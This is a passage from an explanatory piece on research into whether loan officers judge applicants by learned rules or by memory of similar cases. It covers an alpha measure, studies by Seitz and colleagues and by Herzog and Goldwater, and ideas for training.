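α runs from 0, for someone who relies entirely on the rule, to 1, for someone who relies entirely on similar cases. If an officer would estimate 15,000 for the last applicant in the table from memory and 25,000 from the rule, an answer of 20,000 gives an α of .5. One answer could easily be a mistake, so researchers estimate α from many judgments. Seitz and colleagues also note that people tend to use rules when the factors are added together, as in the loan model, and similarity when the factors are multiplied. If a bank's model multiplied income by years of employment, more of its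 officers might rely on memory.

The trainer can also ask officers how they reached their answers. In earlier research that Herzog and Goldwater review, people's reports of whether they had looked for a rule or memorised examples matched how they answered new questions. Such reports may be more useful than a rating of how well someone understands the model, but the trainer should still check them against the answers.

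An officer who has relied on memory is not necessarily less capable. Herzog and Goldwater gave 96 people five tests of learning strategy and three of working memory, and found that whether people preferred rules or examples was unrelated to their working memory. Experiments also suggest that prompting people to compare cases helps them find a rule, so the trainer could put the first and third applicants from the table side by side and ask why repaying 5,000 is enough for one and not the other.
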